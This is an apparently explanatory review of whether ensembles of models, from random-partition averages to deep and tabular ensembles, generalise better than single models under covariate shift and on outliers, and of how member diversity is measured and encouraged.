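Without a shift, the rate for one feature and b = 1 is n^(−2/3), so halving the bound takes 2.8 times as much data. Under a severe shift, extra members let this type of ensemble learn as fast as the shift allows, but that is still slower than learning without a shift.

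The minimum size is also a poor choice in practice, because a rate ignores constant factors. In the bound for this example, the main variance term is proportional to

M²/(1 − (a+1)/M)^(a+1) + M/(1 − a/M)^a.

For a = 2, this is 1,040 with four members and 276 with seven or eight. For a = 5, it falls from 5.8 million with seven members to about 3,300 with 24. With more members it rises again, to about 11,000 for a = 2 with 100 members. Much of that rise may come from the pessimistic factor M, so it isn't good evidence that large ensembles do worse. With infinitely many members, the weight of a training point at x′ becomes proportional to e^(−λ|x−x′|). Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly know of no results on how well models with these weights handle covariate shift.

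### A small ensemble can still learn

An infinite discrepancy makes a bound based on it uninformative, but a small ensemble may still work. The full error bound stays finite because it caps 1/P(U) at n.

For a single partition with a = 2 and b = 1, the capped average grows roughly as λn^(1/3), so the variance bound is of order λn^(−2/3). Balancing this against a squared bias of order λ^(−2) gives λ = n^(2/9) and an error of order n^(−4/9), only slightly slower than the n^(−1/2) rate for four members. With a = 5, the same calculation gives n^(−2/9) for one partition, compared with n^(−2/7) for seven. These are upper bounds, so a single partition may do better.

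Pathak and colleagues reach n^(−2b/(2b+a)) without an ensemble, using a different single model that averages the labels of all training points within a fixed radius of x. Because the radius is fixed, the neighbourhood can't become tiny by chance, as a random cell can. The ensemble in this example therefore makes up for a weakness of its own members, and the theorem doesn't show that ensembles outperform single models in general.

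Pathak and colleagues prove that no method can beat the "best guaranteed rate" on every shift with the same integrated exponent, but a method may beat it on a particular shift. Zamolodtchikov (*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, 2026) reports that single models that adapt to the local density of the data learn faster when the training density follows a power law and the test density is uniform, as in the hospital example. Choosing the best radius separately at each age gives a rate of about n^(−3/5) for a = 2 and n^(−3/8) for a = 5, with b = 1. The radius can then be wide near age 100, where data are scarce, without blurring the predictions for younger patients.

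### Which ensembles and splits satisfy the assumptions

The theorem requires partitions that are independent of the training data and of one another. Ordinary random forests choose their cuts using the training points and labels, so the threshold of a + 2 doesn't apply to them. Each of their leaves contains at least one training point, so their error near age 100 is more likely to come from bias than from an empty cell. The threshold doesn't apply to deep ensembles either, because neural networks don't predict by averaging labels within cells.

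The theorem also requires the support of the test distribution to lie inside that of the training distribution. A hard radial split violates this condition, so its transfer exponent is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for an ensemble of any size.

A graded split can satisfy the assumption if the chance of entering the training set falls slowly enough as remoteness increases. For example, a researcher could rank all patients from u = 0 for the most remote to u = 1 for the most typical, set aside a random third for testing, and keep each remaining patient for training with probability u^a. The test patients are then spread evenly over u, and the training patients have density (a + 1)u^a. If u is the model's only input, this is exactly Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly's example.

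With 9,000 patients and a = 2, the split has 3,000 test patients and about 2,000 training patients. The most remote tenth contributes 300 patients to the test set and about two to the training set. With a = 5, the training set has about 1,000 patients, and on average fewer than one of them comes from the most remote 30%. The split formally satisfies the assumption, but on a dataset of this size it is close to a hard split.

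The training density must not fade much faster than a power of u. Kpotufe and Martinet point out that a density proportional to e^(−1/u) has an infinite transfer exponent. At u = 0.02, e^(−1/u) is about 2 × 10^(−22), while u² is 0.0004.

If the chance of selection never drops below some fixed level, the exponent is 0 and the shift reduces the effective sample size by at most a constant factor. For example, if the density ratio never exceeds 9, then under Pathak and colleagues' result 10,000 training points count as at least 1,111 points from the test distribution. Adding a few test-like patients to the training set also limits the density ratio. If they make up 1% of the set, the ratio can't exceed 100, however quickly the density of the other patients falls.

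With several features, the exponent also depends on how the points are arranged near the outer edge. Zamolodtchikov notes that the earlier exponents become infinite for unbounded inputs, so the features need bounded ranges. Learning can still be possible when an exponent is infinite. According to *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), the worst-point exponent can be infinite even when the average squared density ratio is finite. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) suggests that rates based on earlier exponents may not be the best achievable when the inputs lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

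Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly illustrate their theory with a fit at a = 2, in which single trees vary widely near zero and the ensemble is smoother. They don't report an experiment that varies both severity and ensemble size. The graded split above would allow such an experiment. One could train ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 members for several values of a, tune λ separately for each size, and see whether the error on remote patients takes more members to level off when a is larger.

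## Do ordinary ensembles hold up better than single models under shift?

Ordinary ensembles usually do somewhat better under shift than their own members. It is less clear whether they beat a well-chosen single model, and this may differ between image and tabular data. Very little of the evidence comes from splits by distance. Most image studies test on corrupted or newly collected photographs, and most tabular studies test on data from later dates. Gap splits come closest to testing on outliers, because their test points lie in a region without training data.

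### Corrupted photographs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) did much to establish the reputation of deep ensembles. It compared methods for estimating uncertainty under dataset shift, and Abe and colleagues cite it as evidence that deep ensembles keep their accuracy and calibration better than other methods.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, used the same protocol to compare deep ensembles with two substitutes that need fewer computing resources. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested it on ordinary photographs and on the most severe of the five levels of CIFAR-10-C, which adds blur, fog and other corruptions.

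The first substitute, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this at test time and averages the predictions of several passes.

In the second, BatchEnsemble, the members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Member i uses W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ), which multiplies the weight in row a and column b by the a-th entry of rᵢ and the b-th entry of sᵢ. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each member needs only 1,024 numbers of its own, compared with 262,144 for a separate network.

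| | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 2.55 | 0.32 | |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 2.05 | 0.25 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 1.68 | 0.21 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 2.36 | 0.31 | 0.008 |

The last column is the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

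The deep ensemble gains 1.1 points of accuracy over the single network on ordinary photographs and 1.7 points on corrupted ones. But the single network makes far more mistakes on corrupted photographs, so the ensemble removes only 4% of its errors there, compared with 19% on ordinary photographs. Averaging improves the probabilities more than the accuracy. It cuts the log loss on corrupted photographs by a third, mostly because the ensemble is less confident when it is wrong, though its confidence is still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

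In Zamyatin and colleagues' table, dropout is 0.3 points more accurate than the deep ensemble on corrupted photographs, although they write that the ensemble has the best accuracy on every benchmark. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is best read as a tie, which is still a good result for dropout because it trains only one network.

BatchEnsemble was no more accurate than the single network, and its members barely disagreed. In a separate test on handwritten digits, its four members had almost parallel weights and made nearly identical predictions. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported stronger results, but it used wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the earlier gain to that extra capacity, so their own finding may not extend to larger networks.

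### Can one larger network do the same?

Abe and colleagues present the most serious challenge to deep ensembles. They found that ensembles lie on the same line as single models when accuracy under shift is plotted against ordinary accuracy. They compared the ensembles with 137 single networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. To build the ensembles, they trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then combined four of the five copies of each architecture.

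The tests used newly collected versions of both datasets, photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes from another source, and corrupted photographs. The coefficients of the lines for ensembles and for single networks differed by at most 1%. Log loss and the Brier score followed a similar pattern, although the relationship for log loss was less linear.

The four-member ensemble and the wide network that matched its average score also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. Abe and colleagues computed each model's improvement image by image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary photographs and 0.76 on newly collected ones, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles.

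Their other target was the idea that disagreement between members gives ensembles a special sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs. For one set of class probabilities, define the uncertainty as U = 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is the probability of class c. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

U(average prediction) = variance between members + average U of the members.

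Suppose one ensemble member gives a patient a 90% chance of pneumonia and another gives 50%. The uncertainties of these predictions are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance between the predictions, summed over "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", is 0.08. The averaged prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42, which is the sum of 0.34 and 0.08.

As described earlier, when the members' own uncertainty was the same, the variance between members was almost identical on shifted and unshifted photographs. It would have been higher on the shifted ones if disagreement made ensembles especially sensitive to shift. Abe and colleagues also show that exact Bayesian inference does produce this extra variance, so its absence is a property of these trained networks rather than a mathematical necessity.

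Abe and colleagues accept that diversity still improves the Brier score under shift, but they claim that a better single network gets the same gain by other means.

Abe and colleagues also sorted the baseline networks by ordinary accuracy and combined random groups of four with similar accuracy but often different architectures. These more varied ensembles still fell on the line, as did Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and a third compute-efficient method.

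These results cover neural networks large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, and Abe and colleagues warn that random forests and boosted trees may behave differently. They also note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. A hospital that already has a working network may find it easier to train four more copies with the same code than to design and tune a larger one.

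### When a shortcut stops working

Ensembles have a better chance of outperforming single models when digits appear on misleading backgrounds. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. Each digit had its own set of N backgrounds during training, so a network could get every training label right by memorising the backgrounds and ignoring the digits.

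At test time, Hidayat either swapped the sets of backgrounds between digits or used photographs that had never appeared in training. The digit still determines the label in both cases, so this is formally covariate shift. The shift with swapped backgrounds closely resembles the earlier example with points in two opposite quadrants. The network has seen a "3" and each of the backgrounds in training, but never together. These images are not outliers in the sense of being far from the bulk of the data.

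For a small network of about 62,000 parameters and swapped backgrounds, the gain depended heavily on N:

| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight networks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% | 4.6 points |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% | 17.1 points |
| 32 or more | above 91% | slightly higher | small |

With very few backgrounds, memorising them is so easy that every network does it, and averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the members share. With many backgrounds, even a single network relies mainly on the digit. With an intermediate number, some training runs seem to rely on the shortcut more than others, so averaging cancels some of their mistakes. At eight backgrounds per digit, the share of predictions that matched the background's usual digit fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. Most of the gain came from adding the second member.

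The 17.1-point gain has a 95% interval of 8.4 to 26.8 points. The largest gain with new backgrounds was bigger, 21.9 points (from 45.7% to 67.6%) at four backgrounds per digit. That test makes two changes at once, removing the shortcut and using unfamiliar photographs.

All of these figures come from networks trained with squared error, which is unusual for classification. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the largest gain on swapped backgrounds was 5.3 points, and its interval almost reached zero. The 17-point gain is therefore not a reliable estimate of what an ensemble typically adds.

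The 17-point jump is hard to attribute to better ordinary accuracy, because accuracy on the usual pairings of digit and background was high throughout. Compared with Abe and colleagues' result, this suggests that an ensemble can sometimes rise above the line. But Hidayat also compared an ensemble of two 175,000-parameter networks with a single network of 369,000 parameters. At 16 backgrounds per digit, the single network was 25.4 points more accurate, with an interval from 7.4 to 42.5 points.

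Larger networks did not always do better, however. At eight backgrounds per digit, the two bigger architectures reached only 13.0% and 26.6% when used alone, far below the small network's 71.3%, possibly because they had enough capacity to memorise more backgrounds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the architectures also differ in other ways and Hidayat excluded runs in which the bigger networks failed to learn the training task.

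### Later dates in tabular data

Tabular business data usually shifts because time passes. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) collected eight industrial datasets on subjects such as house prices, loan defaults, grocery deliveries and weather. They trained models on the earliest rows, tuned them on later ones and tested them on the latest. As with other splits by time, the relation between input and label may change too. For example, the same flat may sell for more next year.

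An ensemble of plain neural networks scored better than a single one on all eight datasets. The average improvement was 0.67% on the time-based splits and 0.28% on random splits of the same data. This difference is limited evidence that averaging helps more under shift, because most of the gain on the time-based splits came from two datasets. The ensemble cut the error by 2.4% on house prices and 1.8% on weather, but improved the score by less than 0.2% on each of the other six.

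Boosted trees, which are also ensembles, lost some of their lead over the single neural network. XGBoost, a popular implementation, beat it by 2.02% on random splits but by only 0.91% on time-based ones. XGBoost still did well overall, with an average rank of 2.9 among the methods across the eight datasets. The best average rank was 2.4, achieved by an ensemble of networks that first expand each numerical input into several features.

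Random forests average trees much as deep ensembles average networks, but they ranked worse than a plain single network, with an average rank of 7.8 compared with 5.0. On delivery times, the forest's typical error was 0.596, while the three boosted-tree methods all had errors of about 0.547. Without the forest's results on random splits, we can't tell how much of this weakness comes from the passage of time.

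Averaging networks had a similarly small benefit for predicting flight delays. *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) trained networks on two million flights and tested them on the next 100,000. The typical error was 34.3 for a deep ensemble and 34.6 for a single network, and Monte Carlo dropout matched the ensemble.

### Larger tables and newer ensembles

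In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev and colleagues tested newer methods with up to about ten million training rows. TabM is an ensemble of 16 networks that share most of their weights. TabPack trains 64 separate networks with different settings at the same time, then uses validation data to choose up to 32 of them for the ensemble.

The table below gives their results on later dates with the largest training sets. All the neural networks used the same optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Lower scores are better except for bank fraud, which is scored by average precision, a summary of how many flagged transactions are really fraudulent. Only about 0.5% of the test transactions are fraudulent, so even good bank fraud scores are low.

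| | Single network | TabM | TabPack | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1.443 | 1.397 | 1.403 | 1.407 |
| Restaurant cooking time | 0.4764 | 0.4772 | 0.4762 | 0.4769 |
| Delivery time | 0.5436 | 0.5384 | 0.5408 | 0.5380 |
| Journey time | 0.1586 | 0.1580 | 0.1577 | 0.1585 |
| Financial market | 0.8062 | 0.8059 | 0.8059 | 0.8062 |
| Bank fraud (higher is better) | 0.0809 | 0.0876 | 0.0848 | 0.0849 |

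TabM beats the single network on five of the six datasets, though the difference on the financial data is tiny. The gain is about 3% on weather and 8% on bank fraud. With a different optimiser, the single network's fraud score rises to 0.0829, which reduces TabM's advantage to about 6%. No method is best on every dataset, and boosted trees remain competitive with the neural ensembles.

A larger single network may not replace an ensemble as easily on tabular data as it did in Abe and colleagues' experiments on photographs. TabM usually beat single networks even when their width and depth were tuned, with 100 trials for each dataset and training size. In the width experiment described earlier, wider single networks also brought little consistent improvement under shift. This evidence is indirect because the study did not compare TabM with a single network of exactly the same total size.

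Ensembles don't always take longer to tune and train than single networks. A single network took 7 to 20 hours on the full data with the optimiser used in the table. TabPack took 1 to 3 hours, because it trains its candidates together and uses the best ones instead of discarding all but one, but TabM took 17 to 67 hours.

A tabular foundation model is one large network pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. It reads the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the missing labels without further training. Rubachev and colleagues found that recent versions often did better on data from later dates as the context grew, in some cases up to about a million rows. They did not compare these models directly with TabM, TabPack or boosted trees, so the results don't show which approach handles shift best.

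More context could also do harm. In one test, the training rows came from late spring and the test rows from July. Adding some June rows to the context helped TabPFN, one of the foundation models. But adding more spring rows eventually made its July predictions worse, even with the June rows present. An ordinary network, with the June rows used only to tune its settings and determine when to stop training, was generally more stable.

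### Gaps in the training data

Gap splits test interpolation into regions with no training data. On nine small regression datasets, Antorán and colleagues found that most methods did worse on gap splits than on random ones, with the clearest drop on data about ship propulsion. They ranked the methods by log-likelihood, which rewards both accurate predictions and error bars that match the actual errors. Deep ensembles and variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method, both ranked above Monte Carlo dropout and the paper's own method, which averages predictions from different depths of one network.

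The advantage seems less certain for the prediction itself. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) tested networks with one hidden layer on a narrower gap, the middle 10% of each feature. Across the random and gap splits, a conventionally trained single network was one of the two best methods by squared error. The comparison included Stein variational gradient descent, which trains a set of networks together and pushes them apart, but no ordinary deep ensemble. The proposed method matched the single network's squared error and had better log-likelihood. In a gap, an ensemble may therefore be more useful for its error bars than for its average prediction.

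Averaging can also produce much larger errors than a single model. On random splits of a wine-quality dataset, Antorán and colleagues' ensemble had an average error of 1.93, compared with 0.65 for a single network. The ensemble's error had a standard deviation of 5.7 over 20 splits. Nineteen normal splits and one with an error of about 26 would give almost exactly these numbers, on a quality scale that goes up to 10. Presumably at least one member produced absurd predictions in that split.

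A mean offers little protection against one member with an extreme prediction. If four members predict a quality of 6 and the fifth predicts 136, the mean is 32, while the median is 6. This matters more on outliers, where the training data doesn't constrain a network's predictions. The median might do better there and is worth testing, although only the mean is guaranteed to have a squared error no higher than the members' average squared error.

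### Members that share a pretrained network

Training a large model from scratch several times is often too expensive, so developers pretrain one network and either adapt several copies of it or attach several small parts to it. The ensemble members share most of what they learned, possibly including mistakes.

Starting ensemble members from the same pretrained weights may reduce their diversity, because it removes random starting weights as a source of variation. Jain and Bates found that randomness in training accounts for more of the model's uncertainty than the choice of training sample does. The members can still differ in data order and in the starting values of any new parts.

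In the design that uses the fewest resources, the members share a completely frozen network and differ only in their final layer. Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* that such members can become almost identical. This is expected for linear final layers, since fitting them to fixed features is a convex problem. Different random starts lead towards the same solution, as they did for the straight line fitted by least squares.

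Gillis and colleagues first tried to make the ensemble members differ by penalising similar weights. On a small image network, this raised a measure of weight diversity from 0.04 to 0.98, where 1 means orthogonal. But the predictions still barely differed between members, with a variance of 0.00005, compared with 0.022 for a deep ensemble of ten separate networks. Members with very different weights can still predict the same thing, for instance if the weights differ mainly along directions in which the features barely vary.

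A penalty on the members' internal activations worked better, raising the variance to 0.0093. The calibration error fell from 0.135 to 0.090 with no loss of accuracy, though the deep ensemble's error was only 0.035. These experiments measured calibration on familiar photographs and the ability to detect unfamiliar ones, such as images of unknown classes. They didn't measure whether the more varied members classify outliers of known classes more accurately.

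Changing the final layers would not fix every error. If the frozen network gives an unusual scan the same internal features as a healthy one, no final layer can distinguish the two scans, however much the layers vary.

Adapters allow more variation between ensemble members because they alter the network's inner layers. In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) inserted small trainable matrices into a frozen network that identifies plants in photographs of cauliflower and sweet pepper crops. They saved several versions of these matrices during one training run and averaged their predictions. Under shift, the calibration of these averaged predictions was competitive with that of an ensemble that updated all the weights. But that ensemble's members also came from a single training run, so the comparison doesn't measure how much diversity either design loses relative to independently trained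 networks.

A team with several adapted copies can check whether averaging them could matter by computing the variance of their predictions on unlabelled unusual inputs. If the variance is close to zero, one copy will do almost as well as their average.

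## Does diversity on the training data carry over to outliers?

Diversity on the training data doesn't reliably carry over to outliers. Two members can disagree on some training points and still make the same prediction for every outlier, and the reverse also happens. Among image classifiers, disagreement on photographs like the training data often goes with disagreement on photographs from a shifted distribution, but an ensemble whose members disagree more on outliers isn't necessarily more accurate on them.

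### Measuring how much two members differ

Suppose that members A and B each diagnose the same 100 inliers and the same 100 outliers:

| | Inliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 70 |
| Only A right | 4 | 10 |
| Only B right | 4 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Disagreement rate | 8% | 20% |
| Error correlation | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Yule's Q | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The lower four rows are among the ten measures that Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared. Write N₁₁ for the number of cases that both members get right, N₁₀ and N₀₁ for those that only A or only B gets right, and N₀₀ for those that both get wrong. The disagreement rate is (N₁₀ + N₀₁)/N, or 20/100 on the outliers. The error correlation is

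ρ = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / √((N₁₁+N₁₀)(N₀₁+N₀₀)(N₁₁+N₀₁)(N₁₀+N₀₀)),

which on the outliers is (700 − 100)/1,600 = 0.375. Yule's Q has the same numerator, but divides it by N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁, giving 600/800 = 0.75. For Q and ρ, 0 means that the errors are unrelated.

Kappa compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Two independent members with accuracy p would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the cases, which is 32% when p is 0.8. A and B disagree on 20%, so kappa is 1 − 20/32 = 0.375. Kappa equals the error correlation here because A and B are equally accurate.

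The measures conflict on whether A and B are more diverse on the outliers. The disagreement rate rises and Q falls, which both suggest more diversity, but error correlation and kappa also rise, which suggests less. The members disagree more on the outliers partly because they make more mistakes there, so a claim that an ensemble is "more diverse" under shift means little without the name of the measure.

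Error correlation, Q and kappa need labels, but the disagreement rate doesn't if there are only two classes, because when two members differ, exactly one is right. With more classes, both can be wrong in different ways. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) therefore count how often two members give the same wrong answer, since a vote can't fix those errors. They found more of these shared errors between networks whose weights lie in the same low-loss region than between networks from different regions.

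Two other measures work on unlabelled outliers. Prediction variance, the classifier's counterpart of ambiguity, is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. Gradient similarity compares how the members respond to small changes in the input. If ∇f(x) and ∇g(x) are the gradients of two members' outputs with respect to the input, it is the average over points of

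cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)) = (∇f(x) · ∇g(x))² / (‖∇f(x)‖² ‖∇g(x)‖²).

For example, if A's output rises only with age, and B's rises equally with age and blood pressure, the gradients point along (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the squared cosine is 0.5. Ross and colleagues show that the cosine is also the correlation between the changes that a little random input noise causes in two members' outputs. They found that gradient similarity was often close to error correlation, except in ensembles trained to reduce gradient similarity. But two members with parallel boundaries in different places have a gradient similarity of 1, even though they disagree on every point between the boundaries. The measure is also useless for decision trees, because their gradients are zero almost everywhere.

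### The argument from gaps in the data

Ross and colleagues argue, roughly, that averaging helps on outliers only if the ensemble members make different errors there. Methods that encourage diversity mostly do so through predictions on the training points. But those predictions don't determine what a model does elsewhere, and ordinary training doesn't push the members to differ where there are no data. They conclude that a method should directly encourage diversity on outliers.

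The opening premise, that predictions on the training data don't determine predictions elsewhere, is true as a matter of logic. The two-quadrant example showed that models can agree on every training point and disagree everywhere else. Models can also disagree on some training points and agree on every outlier. Suppose the training patients are aged 40 to 60 and two models use the rules "high risk if over 49" and "high risk if over 51". They disagree about every 50-year-old but agree about everyone under 49 or over 51, including all the outliers.

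Ross and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces ensemble members that extrapolate alike. They built several two-dimensional datasets with large gaps between the groups of points, so that two classifiers could completely agree on the training data and completely disagree in the gaps. They trained pairs of small networks on these datasets and plotted their decision boundaries. Random restarts gave essentially identical boundaries, even though very different ones would have fitted the training data just as well.

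They also tried negative correlation learning (NCL), which trains the members together and rewards them for making different predictions on the training points. With a carefully chosen reward, NCL moved the boundaries sideways within the training data but left them unchanged outside it, so they differed only in the way that the two age rules do. Penalising gradient similarity instead produced boundaries that crossed the gaps in different directions.

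Ross and colleagues designed these datasets to have several perfect solutions, so the plots show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Their results on real data also suggest the problem, since the errors of random restarts on the outliers had an average correlation of about 0.9 or higher in all five radial splits.

Larger image networks behave differently. On ordinary test photographs, Zamyatin and colleagues' measure of disagreement was 0.037 for the deep ensemble, 0.022 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.002 for BatchEnsemble. On corrupted photographs, it was roughly four to five times as high for all three, so the method with the most diversity on ordinary photographs also had the most on corrupted ones. These results show that restarts don't always extrapolate alike, but three methods are too few to establish a rule, and the ordinary photographs were unseen images rather than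 training points.

One can also build ensemble members to agree on familiar data. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, randomly changes a hidden layer of a trained network, then adjusts the next layer by least squares to restore the original outputs on a calibration set. The resulting networks nearly match on that set but can still disagree elsewhere, which supports the premise that agreement on familiar data does not determine predictions on other data. However, Quint's image experiments measure how well the disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs, which is a different goal from classifying outliers correctly.

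### Why NCL is hard to tune

*Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* gives NCL's loss at a training point with label y, for M members with predictions fᵢ and mean f̄. As *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) writes it, the loss is

L = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − λ · (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The first part is the members' average squared error. The second is their ambiguity, multiplied by a reward strength λ. By the ambiguity decomposition, the same loss is

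L = (f̄ − y)² + (1 − λ) · ambiguity.

When λ is below 1, disagreement still raises the loss, but by less than in independent training. If each member can fit the labels on its own, differing from the others doesn't reduce the loss. At λ = 1, the loss depends only on the mean prediction. Above 1, disagreement lowers the loss, and in regression it can do so without limit. If two members predict y + k and y − k, the mean is perfect and the loss is (1 − λ)k², which falls as k grows.

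Classifiers that output probabilities can't drift apart without limit, but a large λ can make a wrong answer lower the loss. Suppose all M members could fit a training point perfectly, for a loss of zero. If one of them instead gives the wrong answer with full confidence, the average squared error is 1/M and the ambiguity is (M − 1)/M². The loss is then below zero if λ is greater than M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two members and about 1.08 for thirteen. Above that threshold, the best solution for such a point changes from complete agreement to one that includes a wrong member.

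This fits what Ross and colleagues saw with two members, assuming they scaled the reward the same way. At low values of λ the boundaries were identical, and at λ = 2 and above one member did no better than guessing. To get members that were different and accurate, they had to search between 1 and 2 for the largest λ at which both still classified at least 90% of the training points correctly.

The useful range of λ can be just as narrow on real data. Ross and colleagues trained two-member ensembles on 1,000 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. NCL was indistinguishable from random restarts over a wide range of low λ, and produced useful diversity only in a narrow range around 1. Above that range, one member predicted death for every patient and the other predicted survival for every patient. Noise in the labels may explain why this happened at a lower λ than on the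 artificial data. If two identical members have a squared error of 0.2, their loss is 0.2, while two members that always give opposite answers have a loss of 1/2 − λ/4, which is lower once λ passes 1.2.

NCL has a better record in regression, where *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* reports good results on many problems, sometimes much better than those of bagging and boosting. The paper recommends keeping λ between 0 and 1. Penalizing disagreement less can help when each member is too simple to fit the data alone, because the members' mean can then fit a pattern that no single member can.

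### When rewarding disagreement does harm

Setting λ = 1 trains the whole ensemble as if it were one model, so training directly targets the ensemble's error, which is what we care about. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that this was less accurate than independent training for all eight types of network they compared on ImageNet, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. For instance, five small ResNet networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

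Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to learner collusion, in which members' predictions differ in ways that cancel out in the ensemble mean. If one member adds five days to every predicted hospital stay and another subtracts five, the mean stays the same but the ambiguity rises sharply. They looked for collusion in four tabular regression datasets by subtracting each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged. In jointly trained ensembles, this typically removed about half of the diversity. Randomly dropping some members also raised the error sharply, as expected if they had been cancelling each other's offsets.

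These experiments used ordinary test data, but collusion seems especially risky on outliers. Offsets of +5 and −5 days cancel in the mean, but nothing in training ensures that they still cancel on outliers. If they become +9 and −2 for a 97-year-old, the mean is off by 3.5 days.

The problem mostly appeared as the reward approached full joint training, so a milder reward may be harmless. On one of the four tables, growing diversity hardly affected the test error.

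In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found that milder rewards can also do harm, but only in some networks. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four methods to encourage or discourage diverse predictions. Encouraging diversity improved about three quarters of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it improved 10%, made 61% worse and had no clear effect on the rest. Discouraging diversity was usually harmless for ensembles of large networks. The pattern was the same on a newly collected set of photographs.

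They propose that this happens because large networks are right, and confident, about most inputs. If two members each give the correct label a probability of 0.98, they can only become more diverse if at least one gets worse. Lowering one of them to 0.5 reduces the ensemble's average to 0.74 and raises its log loss from 0.02 to 0.30. Ideally the reward would affect only mistakes, but nobody knows during training which test predictions will be wrong. Abe and colleagues checked the images on which the reward had increased diversity most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

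If this explanation is right, encouraging diversity should do less harm when predictions are less confident or have no upper limit. The evidence mostly supports this. When large networks were trained with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. On tabular forest-cover data, it consistently helped networks with two layers of 32 units, consistently hurt those with eight layers of 1,024, and had mixed effects on networks in between.

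Neither paper tested methods that act on the members' gradients, so their results aren't direct evidence against penalising gradient similarity. They do give reason for caution about rewarding different predictions on training points that large classifiers already get right. A small network trained on a few hundred patients may well be one of the cases where such a reward helps.

### Does disagreement on outliers predict accuracy there?

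Diversity on the training data often carries over to outliers, but more disagreement usually means lower accuracy. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starts agree on a share of ordinary test points about equal to their accuracy, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). If they disagree on 10% of those points, each is probably wrong on about 10%.

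*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends this to shifted data. When many networks' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on ordinary data, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. This makes it possible to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels for it. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of ordinary inputs and 70% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 94% and 78%. Based on the line through these two points, a network with 92% accuracy on ordinary data should have about 74% on shifted data. In practice, one would use many pairs. The finding also means that pairs that agree more on ordinary data tend to agree more on shifted data, which is the best evidence that diversity can carry over to outliers.

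*Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. The pattern depends on the accuracy line, which is missing for the tissue slides mentioned earlier and, according to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), for the question-answering dataset SearchQA. It would also fail if members shared a mistake, as when restarts all learn the left-right rule in the two-quadrant example. Its theoretical basis was still unclear when *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) examined it.

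Diversity is also a poor guide for choosing between ensembles. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from networks of different designs. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, the more diverse ones necessarily had a lower loss, because an ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus their diversity. But the best ensembles overall had the strongest members and very little diversity, on both ordinary and shifted photographs. On Zamyatin and colleagues' corrupted photographs, the deep ensemble's members disagreed twice as much as those of Monte Carlo dropout, but the two methods tied for accuracy.

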